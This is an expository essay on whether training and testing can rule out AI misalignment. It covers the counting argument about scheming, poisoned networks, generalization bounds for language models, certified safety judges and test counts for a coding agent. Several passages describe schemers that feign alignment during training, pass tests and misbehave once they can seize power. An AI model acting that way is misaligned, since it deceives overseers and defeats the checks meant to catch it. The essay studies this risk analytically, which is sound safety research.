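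The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that treating possibilities as equally likely can give conflicting answers. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. The chord is longer exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre, so picking the midpoint at random along a radius gives 1/2, and picking it at random within the disc gives 1/4. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and the question doesn't determine which set to use.

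For trained networks, we can in principle replace the assumption that all functions are equally likely with real probabilities. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, so a given training procedure has some probability of ending at each function. If we ran it ten thousand times, the share of runs that ended in a misaligned model would estimate the probability on which Arvan's conclusion rests. That probability depends on facts about the training. A neural network isn't equally likely to learn green and grue, even if Goodman's two languages are symmetrical, and researchers can study which it tends to learn. The uniform average from the no-free-lunch theorems is one guess about these probabilities, and real networks don't behave as it predicts.

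### The counting argument about scheming

A more specific argument concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned during training to gain power later. In Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), much of the case for expecting schemers relies on some version of what he calls the counting argument.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model could score well because its goal is gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. These goals are fairly specific. A schemer's goal could be almost anything that extends beyond the training episode, because behaving well now to have more power later would serve almost any such goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that score well, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

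This argument improves on Arvan's because it explains why a misaligned model would match an aligned one throughout training, but it still relies on counting possible goals. Carlsmith says in a footnote that the space of possible goals seems infinite in a way that requires a measure, and that he uses "count" only as a loose approximation to one.

He also gives the standard reason to distrust such counts. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories build cars, because they don't arrange the parts at random. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training could at least halve the set of goals still in play, 100 steps would be enough to overcome those odds, and a very large training run may well have more than a million. (He made up the ratio for illustration.)

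For these reasons Carlsmith puts little weight on the "strict" argument, which treats every individual model as equally likely. He finds a "hazy" version more persuasive: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He calls this version unprincipled and informal.

### The comparison with overfitting

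Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function, while one that overfits (fits its training data but fails on new data) can do almost anything outside the training set. There are "more" overfitting networks, so by the same logic, training should produce one. In fact, neural networks usually generalise, if imperfectly.

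Belrose and Pope quantify the parody using a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions get every training problem right. They report that the share of these functions with over 50% accuracy on new problems was too small for their software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, the share is roughly one in 10 to the power of 185 million, yet the network still generalised to new problems.

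Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* that a network can represent the bad functions, by searching for them on purpose. They trained a network on a two-class problem and added a second term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples from the same distribution. When they started this "poisoned" training from points all along the path that ordinary training took, it always found a bad solution nearby. The bad solutions got nearly every training example right but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gets 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%.

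The same thing happened with photographs of house numbers. Ordinary and poisoned training both reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but test accuracy was 97.1% after ordinary training and 28.2% after poisoned training.

Huang and colleagues explain this by volume. Each solution sits in a basin of weight settings with low training loss, and a partly random search is more likely to land in a large basin than a small one. They estimated basin sizes by measuring how far they could move in 3,000 random directions before the loss passed a cutoff. For the house numbers, the good basins were larger than the bad ones by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. Small differences in width can produce such a gap because volume grows as the width raised to the number of dimensions, and each weight is a dimension. In one of their networks, which had 269,722 weights, a basin only 10% wider would have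 over 11,000 orders of magnitude more volume.

They admit that they don't know the right definition of volume, since rescaling a network's weights can change the volume without changing what the network does. But later work supports the explanation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that, on small subsets of two standard image datasets, poisoned solutions typically had much less volume, even when the wrongly labelled examples amounted to only about 3% of the original training set.

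Huang and colleagues also used the same 50,000 images to train a linear model with slightly more parameters than their network. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but the linear model scored 49% on test images and the network 92%. Whether a surplus of bad solutions leads to a bad result depends on the learner, so it can't be determined by counting functions alone.

### Does the comparison carry over to scheming?

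The overfitting comparison shows that weighting all functions equally is the wrong measure for neural networks. Belrose and Pope go further and reject the principle of indifference altogether. They conclude that both versions of the counting argument fail, and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith replied that his reasoning would indeed have given overfitting a high probability, and that this would have been reasonable before anyone had seen the evidence. As an analogy, suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. A sensible guess is that he ate Chinese food. If we then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about the restaurant much.

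Carlsmith argued that using the lack of overfitting as evidence against scheming requires naming a property that training favours and that non-schemers have but schemers lack. Behaving the same way in training and afterwards is not such a property, because in one sense schemers do this too, by pursuing the same goal throughout. Simplicity is a candidate, but it might favour schemers, whose goals can be very simple. He thinks the disadvantage of the extra thinking that scheming requires outweighs any advantage from a simpler goal.

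Belrose and Pope do offer some direct evidence of this kind. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues that it could now succeed. This seems a better argument than the parody, but it is unclear how well it applies to a model that can reason at length before it acts.

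Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, defended the counting argument by counting programs instead of functions. A rule that takes 10 bits to specify leaves 90 bits free in a 100-bit program, so 2⁹⁰ programs implement it. A 30-bit rule has only 2⁷⁰, about a million times fewer. Counting this way therefore favours simple rules and doesn't predict overfitting. But Byrnes thinks it still favours misaligned goals, because "pursue whatever goal happens to be written here" is a very short specification with a huge number of completions, few of which are what anyone wanted. He grants that the argument has almost no force for models that aren't capable of scheming.

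This version assumes that a model has something like a slot for its goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope deny that training produces such slots. They argue that maintaining machinery that could pursue any goal takes a lot of resources, and that what we call a model's goal is only a summary of its behaviour. Carlsmith answered that people do represent goals explicitly (someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York), and that an AI that plans as people do would have goals in just as solid a sense. Much of the disagreement about counting seems to depend on how minds are built, which counting can't settle.

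The comparison has a further weakness. Researchers learned that networks generalise by testing them on new examples, and an overfitted network fails such tests. A schemer would try to pass them, so they can't provide the same kind of evidence against scheming.

### Can evidence lower the probability?

Arvan's strongest claim is that misalignment remains vastly more probable after any amount of evidence. Suppose someone gives a probability of only 1% to the function that stays honest for good, and spreads the other 99% over functions that turn dishonest on some future date. Nobody can spread it equally over infinitely many dates, because equal shares of any positive size would add up to more than 100%. However the shares are set, the fraction S that lies beyond a date T shrinks towards zero as T moves into the future. If the model is still honest at T, every function that should have turned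 by then is refuted, and the probability that the model stays honest for good is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × S).

Once S has fallen to one in a thousand, this is 91%. The date in Arvan's example, 1 January 2026, has passed without an AI taking power over humanity. He could substitute a later date, but anyone who had given that one a serious probability should now have moved that probability to other possibilities, including "never".

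The claim therefore fails for anyone who gives lasting honesty some positive probability and whose evidence continues to cover the conditions that might trigger dishonesty. Still, if two functions agree on everything observed so far, those observations can't change the ratio of their probabilities. Waiting helps if the trigger is a date, but if it is control of a power grid, a model that never controls one can stay honest for decades without providing any evidence about what it would do if it did.

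Evidence from inside the network can change the ratio even when the outputs agree. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a way to estimate how likely randomly chosen weights are to behave almost exactly like a given network. On an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, the method distinguished a poisoned network from a normal one using only training images on which the two behaved indistinguishably. This was an easy case because the poisoned network gets ordinary test images wrong. A model that misbehaves only when it could seize power might differ much less from an honest one.

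### Gravity, medicines and people

Arvan's reasoning applies to almost everything we rely on. There is a theory on which gravity stops working in 2027, another on which it stops in 2028, and so on for every later year, but only one on which it never stops. Similarly, a medicine could be harmless for as long as anyone has taken it so far and poisonous after that. If step 4 were valid, we should expect gravity to fail and the medicine to poison us. We expect neither because we have grounds for a measure that gives such theories very little weight. For gravity, the grounds are the success of simple physical laws, and for the medicine, they are our knowledge of what the body does with it.

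Arvan partly accepts the comparison in the case of people. He thinks we can get adequately aligned AI only the way we get adequately behaved humans, through policing, military force and social practices that deter misconduct. But deterrence also depends on induction. For every person whom the threat of arrest has restrained so far, infinitely many functions fit their past behavior but have the threat stop working next year. If the proof ruled out trusting a tested model, it would also rule out trusting deterrence.

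He could better reply that an AI, unlike an emerald, can plan. Grue looks contrived because only a philosopher's definition connects time t with the end of the gemologist's examination. But "behave well until you can get away with misbehaving" is an ordinary strategy for an AI with long-term goals and a good understanding of its situation. The weights don't need to encode a date, because the model can work out the right moment when it comes. The idea is also fairly well entrenched, since people have long used it to predict the conduct of embezzlers and double agents. A preference for simple or familiar rules therefore offers much less protection against a function that follows this strategy than against grue.

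Employers face the same difficulty with a dishonest bookkeeper, but they have a long record of past bookkeepers, including dishonest ones who were caught. No such record exists for AI systems much more capable than today's. To that extent, the problem is more serious for alignment than for medicine or physics.

The extra force comes from the assumption that the model plans, not from the infinite number of functions. This assumption affects how strongly a clean test record counts as evidence against scheming, not how common schemers are. If a schemer would certainly pass all 3,000 tests, a tester who gave scheming a 5% probability beforehand should still give it 5% afterwards, and one who started from Belrose and Pope's 0.1% should stay at 0.1%. Lowering either figure requires an observation that a schemer would be less likely than an aligned model to produce, such as good behaviour in a test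 that it mistook for real use.

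## Generalization bounds computed from training data

A coding agent's developer already knows how well it did on its training examples, which far outnumber those it will ever be tested on. That record probably overstates how well the agent would do on new examples, because training picked this model out of a vast number of possible ones for fitting the training examples. Generalization bounds limit the size of the overstatement. Each has the form "the risk is at most the training error plus a penalty". For large neural networks, the penalty is often so big that the bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, like an error rate of at most 100%.

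### The bound for a finite class

Suppose a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten heads, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of them does. If we pick out that person as a gifted tosser, we have learned nothing about their next toss. Training similarly selects a model from many candidates by how well it fits the data, and the penalty in the bound accounts for that selection.

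Take a single model that someone fixed before drawing any data. Let R̂ be its average loss on n independent examples. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the probability that R̂ is too low by more than t:

P(R − R̂ > t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Now let training choose from a finite class H of |H| models. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. So the probability that any model in H has a training error more than t too low is at most |H| × e^(−2nt²). If we set this equal to δ and solve for t, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

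R ≤ R̂ + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Since this holds for all the models at once, it holds for whichever one training ends up with, and nobody needs to understand how training chose it. The logarithm keeps large searches affordable. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, going from one million models to two million raises the penalty only from 2.9 percentage points to just under three. (If H contains only one model, ln|H| is zero, which is why fresh test data give much tighter bounds.)

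### Seven billion parameters

A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to store, so there are at most 2 to the power of 112 billion such models, and ln|H| is about 78 billion. With a million independent examples, the penalty is about 197. The loss never exceeds 1, so this bound is vacuous. The penalty falls below 1 at about 39 billion independent examples and reaches about 0.2 at a trillion.

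Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that language models train on, because the tokens are not independent draws. After "the United States of", the next token is close to certain, and a thousand news reports of one election repeat much of the same content.

One way around this is to treat whole documents as the examples. But if a trillion tokens make up a billion documents, the penalty for our 7-billion-parameter model rises to about 6. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) instead treats each stretch of text that fits in the model's context window as one example. It argues that this is a reasonable model of how a training program feeds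 in data, but acknowledges that internet text doesn't arise that way. Another option is to assume that dependence between tokens fades in a known way. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) derives a bound this way, with an extra factor in the penalty that has the same effect as having fewer tokens.

### Replacing the number of models

|H| counts two models separately even if they label every input alike. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a way to count distinct labellings instead. The VC dimension d of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For example, the rule "call the oatmeal hot if it is above a certain temperature" describes infinitely many classifiers, one for each temperature, but d is only 1 because no threshold labels the cooler of two bowls hot and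 the warmer one cold. On n inputs, a class of dimension d can produce at most (en/d)^d different labellings. In the bound, roughly d × ln(2en/d) replaces ln|H|, and the constants are somewhat larger.

This works for simple classes with infinitely many members, but not for deep networks. If a class can label a set of inputs in every possible way, the textbook no-free-lunch theorem applies to that set, because the labels of some inputs place no restriction on the labels of the others. Large networks can often fit their training sets even when the labels are random. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes VC bounds for deep networks as either intractable or vacuous.

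A more successful approach divides δ unequally among the models. Before seeing the data, we give each model h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of P(h) × δ. The union bound still works, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. Equal weights give back the finite-class bound. If we choose a code in advance and set P(h) = 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits needed to write h in that code, the term becomes L × ln 2. This is a compression bound, and its penalty depends on the description length of the model that training found.

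PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one model to a probability distribution Q over models. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far training has moved Q from P, and they replace ln(1/δ) with ln(2√n/δ). When Q puts all its weight on a single model h, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)).

Statisticians call P a prior, but unlike Laplace's prior about the urn, nobody has to believe it. A badly chosen P makes the bound looser but does not make it false. These bounds therefore avoid the dispute over which worlds are likely, though they still need an assumption about how the data arose.

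Under this formula, the penalty is below 1 only if the model's description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example, and below 0.1 only if it is shorter than about 0.03 bits per example.

### The first bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024; first posted December 2023) was the first paper to meet this budget with a pretrained language model. The loss, in bits per token, was −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so any bound above that is vacuous.

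The theorem requires a loss with an upper limit. This loss has none, so they imposed one by blending the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. They treated documents as the independent examples, which left them with so few examples that they had to compress the model heavily. Their method, SubLoRA, keeps the network's random starting weights and trains only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random rule expands into changes to the weights. The compressed description of the model then needs to include only that list, with each number rounded to one of a few levels.

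The compressed version of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a bound of 12.12 bits and often produced ungrammatical text. With normal training, the same network predicted held-out text far better, at 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits.

The next step was to count tokens instead of documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) compared the loss on each token with the loss expected if that token were redrawn given all the preceding tokens. The difference may depend on the past in any way, but given the past it averages zero. The running total of such differences is called a martingale. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are an example, even if the gambler sets each stake by looking at earlier results. Azuma's inequality gives martingales nearly the same guarantee that Hoeffding's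 gives independent draws, so n could be the number of tokens.

With 1.2 trillion tokens, rounding each weight of a finished model to 2 bits was enough compression, and nobody had to change the training.

| Model | Compression | Bound (bits per token) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M, by documents | SubLoRA | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124M, by documents | rounding only | 70.76 | 15.62 |
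| GPT-2, 124M, by tokens | rounding only | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, by tokens | 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B, by tokens | 2 bits per weight | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, by tokens | 2 bits per weight | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The largest of the three LLaMA2 models has the worst bound because its penalty is based on ten times as many bits as the smallest model's. Our formula puts the penalty at about 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 for the 70-billion one, when the bound is on the share of tokens that a model's top guess gets wrong. The bounds on that share were 47.5% and 58.3%.

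*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that these bounds hold for the 2-bit copies and not necessarily for the original models. To bound an original model's error, Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of a simpler stand-in and add a bound on how often the two models disagree, which they measure on fresh unlabelled data. They have tried this on networks up to the size of GPT-2.

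### Results from 2025 and 2026

The bounds have since improved considerably. Finzi and colleagues used the fact that a good model's loss stays close to what the model itself would predict. When the variation is small, the main part of the penalty shrinks in proportion to the number of bits per token instead of its square root. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter, they estimate a penalty of about 2.6 bits per token, on top of a training loss of about 2.9. They computed such bounds for the Pythia family of open models, except the largest, with 12 billion parameters, because it no longer worked properly after rounding to 4 bits.

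*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes a trained model as a list of selections instead of compressing its weights. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which of them the student learns from. Anyone who knows the student's starting point, the training rule and the random seed can rebuild the trained student from the list. Each selection takes few bits if the student and teacher already nearly agree, however many parameters they have.

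For models of up to about a billion parameters, this method gave tighter bounds than 4-bit rounding would have given even if rounding had not worsened the models' performance. The bounds also improved as the models and their training sets grew together. If the trend continues, the penalty will approach zero. However, the certificate applies only to the student, so developers with an existing model have to train a student to imitate it to get one.

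So theory can now guarantee something about how a large language model generalizes, and the question is which quantity the guarantee covers.

### What a bound on next-token loss leaves out

For LLaMA2-7B, the bound of 4.28 bits applies to the 2-bit copy and holds with 95% confidence. It limits the copy's average loss on next tokens freshly drawn from the process that produced the training text, given the contexts in that text. Lotfi and colleagues say the bound doesn't cover new contexts. They argue that this average loss is still informative because many contexts allow a wide range of continuations, and they found that an estimate of it had a correlation of about 98% with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other language tasks.

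A low next-token loss has very little to do with whether an agent deletes files or deceives its user. It means that the model accurately predicts what people write, including lies. If the text contains a fraudster's email, the model gets a low loss by continuing it as the fraudster did.

Averaging also hides rare events. Suppose one token in ten million decides whether a command deletes the wrong folder, and the model has a loss of 20 bits on that token every time. This raises its average loss by 0.000002 bits, which is too small to detect with a bound measured in whole bits.

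Much of an agent's context also comes from its own earlier commands and their results. A guarantee about single tokens after human-written text doesn't extend to a long series of actions in which one mistake leads to another. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own bounds and suggest that bounding the quality of what a model generates may matter more.

The chat versions of LLaMA2 have worse generalization bounds than the base models because they are worse at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect after training them to answer questions instead. The worse bounds therefore don't indicate that the chat models are less aligned.

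### Bounds on preferences and safety labels

The loss in the theorem need not concern text, so a developer could choose one that measures the behaviour of interest. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) did this for success on whole tasks in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, then transferred what it had learned to a copy of the original model with an adaptor, a very small set of numbers that adjusts the fixed weights. Only the adaptor counts towards the description length, because the original model existed before the training tasks were drawn. The guaranteed accuracy came within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy in all four areas.

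In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) come closer to alignment by certifying safety judges, which are models that classify another model's response to a prompt as safe or unsafe. On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled responses, ordinary adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and every bound was vacuous. Even the smallest adaptor used nearly the whole budget of 2.9 bits per example.

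They then shrank the adaptor, in one setting to 80 bits for a judge with 8 billion parameters. By our formula, an adaptor of that size adds only about one percentage point to the guaranteed error rate on BeaverTails. With these smaller adaptors, the guaranteed error rates fell to between 16.9% and 22.6%, but actual accuracy also fell by 2.1 to 6.7 points. Most of the remaining guaranteed error is the judge's own error, which better mathematics will not remove. The certificate also lapses if anyone changes the monitored model, its system prompt or the mix of prompts, and someone must then compute a new one from freshly labelled data.

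Many developers train models on preference data, in which annotators choose the better of two responses. They fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to earn high rewards. *VRM* (2026) proves a PAC-Bayes bound on how often a reward model disagrees with annotators about which response is better. Such a bound applies to pairs like those in the dataset. It doesn't cover what the language model will do after training against the reward model, because that training changes the responses the reward model has to score. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) adds a separate term for this shift, and collecting more pairs of the original kind does not shrink that term.

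Moving to safety data thus makes the loss more relevant but the examples much scarcer. Suppose a developer gives the coding agent an 80-bit adaptor and trains it on 100,000 independently drawn tasks, and the finished agent deletes nothing without permission on any of them. A model with no training errors has a sharper bound without the square root, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n, which here is about 0.06%. At a million tasks a day, that still allows almost 600 unauthorised deletions daily. The usual assumptions about the distribution and the scoring still apply.

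A scheming model that behaves well throughout training could receive the same certificate, and the certificate would be true, because the model's risk on the training distribution is low.

### Loose bounds and dangerous models

A vacuous bound proves neither that a model is good nor that it is bad. In Lotfi and colleagues' experiments, the normally trained GPT-2 made the best predictions but had the worst bound. Anyone choosing a model by its bound would have preferred the version that wrote ungrammatical text.

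The poisoned house-number network from the previous section, which got 71.8% of the test images wrong, helps to explain why some bounds have to be loose. It fitted its training data as well as the ordinary network did, so a bound that depends only on the architecture and the training error must be the same for both. To hold for the poisoned network, that bound can't be much lower than 71.8%. It is loose for the ordinary network because it must also cover the worst network that training could have produced. Compression bounds can be tighter because they depend on the particular network that training did produce.

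These bounds apply to machine learning generally, not just to alignment. The finite-class penalty is the same for a network that recognises house numbers and one that runs commands on a developer's machine if they have the same number of bits and examples. People relied on image classifiers and spam filters for years while the best available bounds for them were vacuous, and most still don't compute one. Instead, they count the model's mistakes on held-out data, which removes ln|H| from the formula. Lamb and colleagues wanted to avoid holding data back because expert safety labels are scarce and expensive, but a developer who can afford the labels doesn't need to compress anything.

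## Testing a finished model and the number of tests it takes

If the developer freezes the coding agent before drawing the test tasks, Hoeffding's inequality applies to that one agent without the penalty for selection. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so an agent with more parameters doesn't need more tests. With 3,000 tests and 95% confidence, the second term is about 2.2 percentage points.

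The 2.2% bound is higher than necessary for an agent that passed every test. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1, including losses that vary widely from task to task, but a loss that is nearly always 0 hardly varies. If the loss is always either 0 or 1, we can calculate the bound exactly.

### The 3/n rule

An agent with failure rate R passes one randomly drawn test with probability 1 − R, and n independent tests with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. The higher R is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. To find the rate at which its probability has dropped to δ, we solve

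(1 − R)ⁿ = δ, which gives R = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3, so n tests with no failures support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that limit is 0.1%, about 22 times lower than Hoeffding's bound.

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general version in 1934. If x of the n tests fail, the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have probability δ. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a two-sided form that also gives a lower limit. It splits δ between the two ends, which turns the 3 into about 3.7. The one-sided limits for our agent are:

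| Failures in 3,000 tests | Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) | Deletions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.56% | 5,600 |

The last column assumes a million tasks a day, so users will run 3,000 tasks, the number tested, in a little over four minutes. At that rate, the clean record can't rule out a thousand file deletions a day. Lowering the limit to one expected deletion a day takes about 3 million clean tests, and lowering it to one a year takes about 1.1 billion. In general, to be 95% confident that the agent will cause less than one failure on average over some period, testers need about three times as many clean tests as users will run tasks in that period.

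To be likely to pass, the agent also has to fail much less often than its certified rate. An agent that fails on one task in a million would get through 3 million tests without a failure only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would have to fail on no more than about one task in 28 million.

Still, 3 million tests are possible for software. If each took ten minutes, one machine would need 57 years, but a thousand machines running copies of the agent would need three weeks. Scoring the results might take longer, especially if a person has to decide what each user meant to allow.

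### Testing again on the same tasks

The 3/n rule assumes one agent and one set of tests. Suppose a laboratory has 100 versions of the agent, and each deletes files without permission on 0.15% of tasks. Each version has a 1.1% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but if the versions fail independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them passes. If the laboratory certified that a passing version's failure rate was below 0.1%, the certificate would be false.

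The union bound handles this as it handled selection during training. If we allow each of N versions a probability of δ/N that its bound is wrong (the Bonferroni correction), the bound rises from 3/n to ln(N/δ)/n. That is about 6/n for 20 versions and 10/n for a thousand, so choosing the best of several finished models loosens the bound only a little, as long as the laboratory corrects for the number of versions tested.

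Repairing the agent and then reusing the same tasks weakens the evidence even more. Suppose the agent fails two of 3,000 tasks, and the developer studies those failures, changes the agent and runs all 3,000 again. The second run would show no failures whether the developer had fixed a general fault or only added an instruction about the two folders involved.

The correction for N versions no longer helps much, because the next version now depends on the test results. If the developer sees which tasks failed, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of results and potentially a different repair for each. Using that number for N in the exact formula raises the limit from 0.1% to about 50%. But if the developer learns only that the agent failed, and stops at the first pass, 20 attempts need no larger a correction than choosing among 20 versions, because the feedback doesn't show which tasks failed.

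The simplest remedy is to draw fresh tasks after every change. If tasks are scarce, developers can reuse them with a "reusable holdout", a program that stands between the developer and the test data and limits how much each answer reveals. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods of writing instructions for a language model that screens requests to detect attacks. One method wrote 20 candidate instructions before testing any of them and applied the Bonferroni correction. The other kept rewriting its instructions in response to results from a reusable holdout, and had to stop when it reached the limit on the total information the holdout could reveal.

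No certified instruction missed more attacks on fresh data than its certificate allowed. Jawad and colleagues could certify an instruction from the fixed list in only eight of twelve settings, but they could certify one from the rewriting method in all twelve. However, the certificates allowed the screening model to miss 10%, 20% or 30% of attacks, far more than one in a million, and they don't cover an attacker who tries many variants of the same attack.

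### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years with one test copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

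Finding and fixing bugs doesn't get around this. In one program they examined, the probability of failure per input was 98% after programmers had removed one bug and 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it lowers the failure probability less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

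Littlewood and Strigini also describe the difficulty for a particular program instead of for the testing procedure. Someone who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure should give even odds that it will fail within the next t hours. For the coding agent, we can use Laplace's prior from the urn example, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m tasks are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean tests, this is almost exactly 50% for the next 3,000 tasks and 0.3% for the million tasks of the first day.

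A more optimistic prior gives better odds, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but the testers can run it for only a thousand. They would essentially have to believe that the program met this requirement before they began testing.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) addressed the same question for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about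 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before their release.

### What engineers do when they can't run enough tests

Regulators certified the aircraft anyway. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could produce a trustworthy number. The guidelines relied instead on good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far short of the assurance needed. *Design for Validation* reports that an official of the British Civil Aviation Authority, which had certified the Airbus A320, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The paper proposes designing systems so that their reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure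 accurately.

The British nuclear industry took a similar approach. Its guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in every 10,000 times the plant calls on it. Any further safety had to come from separate protection systems. Testers can reach this level, because about 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim of one in 10,000.

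Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping designs simple, changing as little as possible from designs with a good record, and putting safety-critical functions into small, separate subsystems. The filter that blocks the coding agent's delete commands follows this advice. The advice is hard to apply to the network itself, because further training can change nearly all of its weights at once. Engineers can therefore rarely argue that a new model is safe because it differs from the old one in only a few places they understand.

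Makers of self-driving cars gathered the missing evidence after putting the cars into service. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, has driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that people driving the same distance would have had 841 more crashes with injuries. The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo covered it in service rather than in trials before release.

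Evidence about common outcomes arrived much earlier than evidence about rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, which is plenty to compare crash rates. Human drivers would cause fewer than one death on average over the same distance, so 50 million miles is far too few to compare death rates.

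A developer could release the coding agent in the same way. If 1% of the work goes to the new version, it handles 10,000 tasks a day and reaches 3 million in 300 days. A deletion during that period harms one user instead of thousands. This is probably the most useful remedy for ordinary faults, but it works only if someone notices each failure and the first few do tolerable harm. That may not be true of a system that hides its failures or causes irreversible harm.

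### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A passed test looks the same whether the model had a 10% chance of failing that task or a one-in-a-billion chance. Language models generate words by sampling from probabilities they compute, so testers can often estimate the chance of failure, either by running the same task many times or by reading the probabilities directly.

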